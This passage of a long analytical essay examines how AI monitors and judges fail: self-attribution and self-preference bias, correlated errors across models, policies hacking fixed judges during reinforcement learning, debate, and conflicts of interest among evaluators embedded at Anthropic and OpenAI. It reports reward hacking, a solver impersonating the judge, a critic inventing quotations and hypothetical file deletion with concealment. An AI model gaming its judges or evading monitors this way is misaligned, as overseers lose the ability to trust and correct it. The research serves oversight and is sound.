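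Ordinary testing would often miss the problem. A company usually tests a monitor on a fixed collection of actions by people or other models, because it can reuse the collection and already has the right answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two formats that had caused trouble, its AUROC was 0.99 in both. A company might set its cut-off based on this result, then have the model review its own patches and get a much worse monitor than the one it tested. The comparison also rules out the wording of the prompt as the cause, since the bias would then have appeared with GPT-5's patches too. Fixed tests can sometimes detect the effect, however. In a set of prewritten computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, ratings shifted even though the model had taken none of the actions.

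These exercises were short, and nobody knows how large the bias would be after an agent had worked for hours. A simple remedy is to copy the action and its history into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more computation, because a follow-up question can reuse work already done in the original conversation. Some researchers also worry that capable models might deliberately cover for one another. Self-attribution bias shows that a monitor can give similarly lenient ratings without intending to.

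### Kinship: favouring its own answers

A model judging an answer in a new conversation no longer sees it as its own earlier turn, but it can still favour answers it wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to mark answers against checklists of pass-or-fail criteria. For coding problems, each criterion was a test that the program either passed or failed, so the correct mark didn't depend on taste. The researchers compared how often a judge passed its own answers on criteria they had failed with how often it did the same for answers from unrelated models.

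GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed output as an unrelated model's. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1, the value that indicates no bias, for the largest Gemma model. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the order of leading models in a ranking.

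Some of this has an innocent explanation. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one may pick its own out of bias, or because it cannot do the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these two causes by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that picks the substitute just as often is confused and has shown no favouritism. They applied this check to the methods of four earlier studies and found that uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

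On one test of general helpfulness, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) showed no self-preference after the correction, but the 7-billion model was 4.9 percentage points too likely to choose its own inferior answer, and the 32-billion model 11.9 points. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found a similar pattern. Strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are better, but when they are wrong, they also favour themselves more often than weaker models do.

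The factor of 20 for GPT-5 probably overstates the bias in a similar way, because a very capable model's few failures tend to be on the hardest tests. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. So the bias seems real but smaller than the headline figures, and better models do not reliably have less of it.

### Kinship across companies: shared errors

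Using a different company's model as the monitor may not help as much as one would expect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, their similarity is

(0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5

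which means half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The researchers' own measure refines this by treating two different wrong answers as disagreement, and by using the probability that each model gives to every option.

Across nine judges, models whose answers were more similar to the judge's received higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy, which suggests that the judges weren't just rewarding better models. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model 67% of the time, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues point out that these are correlations, and proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

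They also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and found that errors overlapped even more between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

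This matters for any plan that combines monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the misses correlate at 0.2, both will miss about 3%. At 0.77, both will miss about 8%, so the second monitor adds very little. The correlations in monitoring may differ from those in forecasting, but a company can measure them before it relies on a second model.

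### Reward: when the judge takes part in training

Developers often train one model, the policy model, using scores from another, the judge. Training makes answers that the judge scores highly more likely. A fixed judge has no stake in this because it doesn't change when the policy model does well. It can still become useless, because training leads the policy model to answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

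In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models on school maths problems, using fixed judges that had no access to the correct answers. In 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judges accepted more and more answers, but no policy's accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points. With one judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A typical accepted answer correctly calculated how many pictures each of three children drew, then wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

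The table shows how often five of the judges accepted wrong answers from the same half-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
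| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training were fooled less by the policy during it (a correlation of −0.69). Being related to the policy did no visible harm here, as the largest Qwen judge was related to it but held up better than the Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking matters more than the percentages.

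Judges may also be harder to exploit if they reason before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies severely exploited judges that gave a verdict directly, while policies trained against reasoning judges also earned rising scores from a larger "gold-standard" model. But that model was itself an AI judge, so some of the improvement could reflect errors it shared with the training judges.

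Another option is to train the judge as the policy changes. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a fixed judge fell from 58% to below 52% on a maths test, while the judge's scores rose sharply towards the maximum. When the developers updated the judge alongside the policy, the scores stayed near the middle of the scale and accuracy reached 58.05%. Joint training did not give this judge a stake in the policy's success, because the updates corrected how it distinguished good answers from bad ones as the policy found ways to exploit it.

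The result is very different when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself. In one such method, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for matching its own most common answer. The model acts as both judge and policy, so the two succeed together whether or not the answer is true. It can easily earn the reward by giving the same answer every time. *Co-rewarding* (2025) shows accuracy under this method rising briefly, then collapsing to zero.

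### The case for a close monitor

Kinship with the policy model can make a monitor more competent, though so far it has looked like a defect. A weaker model may not follow a clever patch well enough to see what is wrong with it, while a copy of the policy model can at least read the code as well as its author could. GPT-5's score of 0.99 came from rating its own patches. Sharing every weight with the author did not hurt its performance, at least for bugs that software tests can detect, although authorship did.

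Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured both sides of the trade-off with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They calculated how much a checker improves a solver's accuracy if the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

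Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate checkers overall. But they were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked another model in its family, and most when it checked a model from a different family. Even across families, a checker whose solutions resembled the solver's accepted more errors and helped less.

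Part of the reason may be that modern models already check their own answers. Lu and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen 3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% from two older families. By the time a model that checks its work submits an answer, it has probably fixed many of the errors that a copy of it would notice.

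The best monitor in these results is a strong model from another family. The company with the most capable model cannot buy one of equal strength, so its options are a copy of its own model and a weaker outside model. Suppose the copy catches 95% of ordinary errors but none in the blind spots it shares with the policy model, while the outside model catches 80% of errors of every kind. The copy does better if shared blind spots account for less than about 16% of errors. At that share, either monitor alone would catch 80%, and using both would catch about 96% if their misses were otherwise independent.

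A different model can be useful even when it is weaker. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### A predictor with no goals

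Choosing a more distant monitor reduces kinship. A more ambitious idea is to build one with no preference about outcomes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed such a monitor, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and separate software would block the action if the chance was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a software patch, for which the Predictor could estimate the chances of fixing the flaw, interrupting an essential service and creating a new weakness.

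*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses "disinterested" to mean that the Predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Developers would fix the data in advance and adjust the model only according to how well it explains that data. They would never reward an answer for what happened after someone acted on it, or choose between versions of the model on that basis. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would never favour one effect over another. Training would still push the Predictor towards accuracy despite its lack of stake, much as the second-year bonuses did for auditors in Gujarat.

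People's writing is full of flattery, salesmanship and self-interest, which a model trained on it can learn to imitate, so the framework records most text as a claim that somebody made. It would record "The agent says the patch is safe" as a fact about the agent, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the patch is safe.

The main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded use would carry more than a set level of risk:

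chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible Predictors that do equally well on the training objective, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and this is very unlikely to happen by accident. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

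Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper sets requirements for processing the data but gives no finished algorithm, so there is no catch rate to compare with those of existing monitors. The bound addresses honesty much more directly than competence, since it leaves out honest mistakes from too little data or computing power. It also leaves out misuse by people and several Predictors acting together.

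According to the theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a filter weaker than the agent cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. If the filter is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. The original proposal partly answers the second point: people may deploy powerful agents whether or not it is wise, and a guardrail would then be better than nothing. That answer does not solve the problem of a guardrail too weak to understand the agent it guards.

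### Debate: giving models opposed stakes

Debate relies on self-interest instead of trying to remove it. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. Because their stakes are opposed, each debater has a reason to find the other's mistakes. The judge should still be disinterested, but its job is easier than a lone monitor's because the debaters have already searched for mistakes.

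Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on hard maths problems. The model played both solver and critic, using the same weights. A weaker, fixed judge read each exchange and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so their rewards were exactly opposed even though they were the same model.

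Reward affected the critics' behavior more than their instructions did, and more than being related to the models they checked. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only real flaws. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whatever their instructions.

Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. Roughly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

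Like other overseers with an opposed stake, the critic had a motive to find harm that was not there. In early trials it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. That limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. In preliminary tests, fixed critics from outside did no better than no critic, which suggests that a critic has to improve along with the solver.

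Models can also debate without any special training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three pairings, debate raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors and the judges tended to repeat the critics' objections instead of checking them. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, so a company could get most of it without running rebuttals.

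Debate can also help human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on obscure scientific and technical topics. About half of the participants began with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and advice from one side had no significant effect. But participants were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

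AI judges gave less consistent results. In one test by the same researchers, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Groups of AI judges did not significantly improve on these results. When similar models discussed a case, a judge that was alone in being right switched to the wrong answer more often than a judge that was alone in being wrong switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in more varied groups.

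## Evaluators embedded in AI companies: METR, Accenture and OpenAI's assessors

Outside evaluators of AI have tested models before release and relied on the company's own account of how it trained and used them, much as a monitor model receives only the text that its developer passes to it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies let evaluators work inside them, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, soon promised the same.

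By mid-November Anthropic had separate arrangements for embedded evaluators with the nonprofit METR and the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. None of these evaluators can stop a release. Their only control right is to publish what they find, and the companies have kept some control over publication.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies advanced AI agents to assess whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations from foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and many others, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. But it accepts access to models and "significant free tokens", the units AI companies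 use to meter and sell the use of their models. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but the company can require them to remove some sensitive information.

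Evaluators' right to publish had been hard to settle. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR responded in the approach to risk assessment that it posted on 14 October by keeping the right to tell readers when a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend heavily on the missing material.

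METR had less control over what it could publish in the spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A company could keep a non-public fact out by not approving it. Under the newer terms, the company has to strike the fact out, and readers can learn that it did.

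### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic had announced its other partner, Accenture, a month earlier in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. It will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and "red-team" them (attack them to find weaknesses). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

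Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In its October update, Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

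Accenture fits that description awkwardly. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's model. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. TechInformed quoted Anthropic as calling this its largest deployment. Accenture is therefore a supplier to Anthropic, a big customer, and a partner in selling the product that it evaluates.

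These commercial ties probably make Accenture more thorough in private testing but more timid in public reporting. Suppose Faculty finds that Claude sometimes deletes a client's files and then hides what it did. Accenture would strongly want Anthropic to fix the fault, because its own developers and clients would suffer. It would be less keen on a prominent public report, because it is trying to sell those clients services that run on Claude.

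The money is harder to judge. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, which is small for a firm of Accenture's size but probably large for Faculty, whose managers will write the reports. Accenture's own billion-dollar investment gives it a reason to protect its reputation, because a firm known to have whitewashed a client would struggle to sell evaluations to anyone else. But the investment pays off only if AI companies keep inviting evaluators in, so Accenture also has a reason to keep its host happy.

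The September announcement described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. In October Anthropic gave METR that access, but gave its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. So the evaluator with more to gain from Anthropic's success has less freedom to publish findings that would embarrass the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI published its terms for safety assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, described the four areas and seven principles, which included time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor made them public. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

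Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

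Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is significant because those models may be the most capable ones, and outsiders have no other way to learn about them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to it. This means a body with some authority sees everything, which a redacted report does not normally offer, but the committee is part of the foundation above the company and is not a public body.

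Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that training rewards models for subverting oversight and that models have tried to subvert it in internal use. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

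Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to meet a deadline. Apollo can report this if it can find the logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. But candid talk with staff is one of the main things an evaluator gains by working inside a company, and the rule gives the company control over much of what the evaluator can report from it.

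METR's first OpenAI project covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, has OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

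Goodfire also has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a rival that could gain from bad news about OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners are not desperate to please OpenAI, but they still have a reason to please a possible buyer.

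OpenAI has fairly clearly not kept Altman's promise of "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not met the pledge, but he welcomed its decision to invite credible partners when nobody had forced it to.

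| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens, desks and equipment | Anthropic, while Accenture also invests its own money | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
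| What access do they get? | Close to an employee's | Less than METR's | Whatever OpenAI agrees each project needs |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, but it has no veto | Accenture has narrower rights to publish than METR | OpenAI can request redactions |
| How does it end? | No fixed term, but Anthropic can withdraw access | Both sides have five-year investment plans | After six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

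The researchers in Gujarat changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them. METR and Transluce have dealt with the problem of who pays, but in every column the company still picks its own evaluator.

### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have a stake in keeping its access to a company's models. METR can study Anthropic's unreleased models only with Anthropic's permission, and its standing with donors, governments and job applicants rests partly on being one of the few organisations with such access. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the forms of leverage that the evaluators' own standard for independence cannot address.

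Suppose another year inside a company is worth $5 million to an evaluator, counting the research it could do and the donations that research would attract. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that year by 20 percentage points, candour costs the evaluator $1 million in expectation. A $5 million fee at the same risk would create the same pressure. Refusing cash helps only because the evaluator then risks losing just its access, rather than both its access and a fee.

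An evaluator can reduce the pressure by working with several companies, as METR does, though this works less well if a harsh report about one company makes the others nervous. An evaluator can also build up reserves, which METR is well placed to do. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, records about $71 million in commitments from donors in the six months to August 2026.

The other way is to ensure that expelling an evaluator would damage the company's reputation. Anthropic announced METR's access prominently, so ending it after a critical report would make the news. OpenAI's pilots expire on their own, so the company can decline to renew one without attracting press attention. Transluce expects to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final, so it will be writing its first report while its next period of access is still undecided. A longer fixed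 term, agreed before the work starts, would remove much of this pressure on evaluators and place little burden on OpenAI.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's conduct is a more direct guide to its independence than rules about money are. By November, METR had written enough about Anthropic to provide some evidence of that conduct.

METR reviewed risk reports from Anthropic in March and May 2026, then published reviews of two sections of the August report. The first, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and covered the risks of letting AI do AI research. For the second review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the mid-July models carried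 a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An evaluator that only wanted to protect its access would probably have left out the second point. A company sets an early-warning threshold to show that it will notice danger in time, so it is awkward for the company when an outsider says its models may already have crossed that threshold.

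The review is weaker evidence about how METR would behave when more was at stake. Anthropic could accept the criticism and still carry on with its plans, because METR agreed that the risk was low. A timid evaluator might be strict about the threshold while calling the risk low, but so might an honest one if the risk really was low. Only a finding of unacceptable risk would distinguish the honest evaluator from the timid one, and METR has not yet had to decide whether to publish such a finding about a company that hosts it.

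METR's agreement also covered only the models of mid-July, and its other publication of 5 November was about how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

### The redactions of November

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

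METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

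The notice shows that METR will use its right to report redactions, even when this leads to several unflattering headlines about its host. But it does not show that Anthropic was hiding bad news. Competitors would want details of how a company doubled its pace, so the stated reason for the redactions is believable. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

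An episode in the same documents suggests that Anthropic did not use its power to suppress everything embarrassing. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

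A firm with a stake in Anthropic's reputation could easily have ignored the difference between 1.97 and 2, because the public statement was not false. The correction is probably the best evidence that METR is really independent. But investors may be pleased that a company is progressing twice as fast as before, so the correction may have hurt Anthropic less than its tone suggests.

Even if METR is honest, the redactions mean that readers must take a good part of its conclusions on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists conclusions that METR was able to publish, including that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That claim is alarming if true. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against such reliance on opaque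 judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

Anthropic's redaction right covered any non-public information, which in a private company is almost everything. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are narrower as written, because they forbid redacting a finding merely for being unfavourable. A simpler improvement would be to have someone outside both organisations, with clearance and no commercial interest, read the full text and confirm that the redactions match the stated reason.

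### The case that METR is too close

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, before the October and November reviews, but most of its objections concern METR's position and would apply however well METR behaved.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that METR's staff would often fail that test. METR's refusal of cash does not address these ties. The laboratory work by Bazerman and others suggests that disclosing them would not fully solve the problem, especially for overall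 judgments such as METR's view that the risk was low.

The second objection is that tokens are worth money. They are the main thing AI companies sell, and Gyges estimates that METR's supply would fetch many millions of dollars. The tokens METR spends on testing Anthropic's model are not income, just as a car that a manufacturer lends to a road tester is not income. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to buy them. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for those tokens itself, which would make the objection much weaker.

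The third concerns donors. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker in AI safety, are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut the tie, but notes that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would go to METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

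METR's rule against donations from AI company employees does not cover this case, because investors are not employees. This gap matters because investors in Anthropic gain from its success as surely as its staff do. But $10 million is small compared with what METR has raised elsewhere, and any influence would have to pass from investors through a grant-maker and a research institute to reach anyone writing a report. Donors who fund AI safety also tend to worry about AI, and METR describes its purpose partly as giving early warnings, so any bias from its funding could just as well be towards finding danger.

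Bak-Coleman also points out a gap in the rules on employment. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators now use, includes a checklist question about whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the AI company, but none about people who left recently or hope to join. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but the correct answer on the AEF-1 checklist was still "No". Another METR employee had recently left OpenAI before contributing to a report that covered OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

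A four-year ban would be impractical in this field because it would exclude anyone who had worked at a leading developer since about the launch of ChatGPT. Four years of disclosure would impose almost no burden. Pending job offers deserve stricter treatment, because the evaluator can remove the conflict by leaving the team or postponing the talks. OpenAI's pilot protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which may close part of this gap.

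Gyges's remaining objections are about power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The small scale of METR's work supports the first objection. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half of one person's working year, and 15 interviews cover a tiny share of Anthropic's staff. That may be enough to answer one well-defined question about research speed, but not to notice misconduct that nobody has pointed out. The second objection applies to every arrangement in the table, including Accenture's, but not to bank examiners, because a bank cannot end their access.

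### Who else could do it

METR's defenders usually argue that few outsiders could do the work. Twice in 2026, METR supplied a person to attack a company's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, first at Anthropic in March and then at OpenAI, where someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined in. Each exercise lasted three weeks, and METR says both found new vulnerabilities. The companies' own security staff had presumably been looking for the same flaws. Nobody paid METR according to what it found, so these results also count against the worry that an overseer without a stake will not bother to look.

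Evaluators get both their skill and their social ties from working at the leading developers, or close to people who do. An independence rule as strict as the one for financial auditors would currently select evaluators who know much less. Accenture is an alternative with far more staff than METR and fewer social ties to the developers, but it has a commercial interest that METR lacks.

Some critics suspect that evaluators exaggerate their own importance. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* argues that METR presents old problems as new and invisible from outside, a framing that justifies more access and a permanent role for the evaluator. METR does gain if people believe that only insiders can judge the risk. But the claim that outsiders can't see the problems is not just self-promotion, because METR worked out the figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private report.

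OpenAI's pilots may soon provide a check that METR's work at Anthropic has lacked. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's training, with separate staff and separate reports. If their material overlaps, each report will be a rough check on the other, and a serious problem that appears in only one would be worth explaining.

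## Licensed private verifiers, and insurers as the alternative

METR, Accenture and OpenAI's assessors work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation. Lawmakers in Washington and several states want outside checks that are based in law. Under their usual plan, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private bodies that it trusts to judge whether a developer has achieved it. The developer then hires one of these bodies, which are called independent verification organisations.

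Under the plan, the government can revoke a verifier's licence, but the developer usually chooses the verifier and pays its fee. Critics expect verifiers to be lenient with the companies that hire them. Some would prefer insurers to do the job, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

### From an academic idea to statutes

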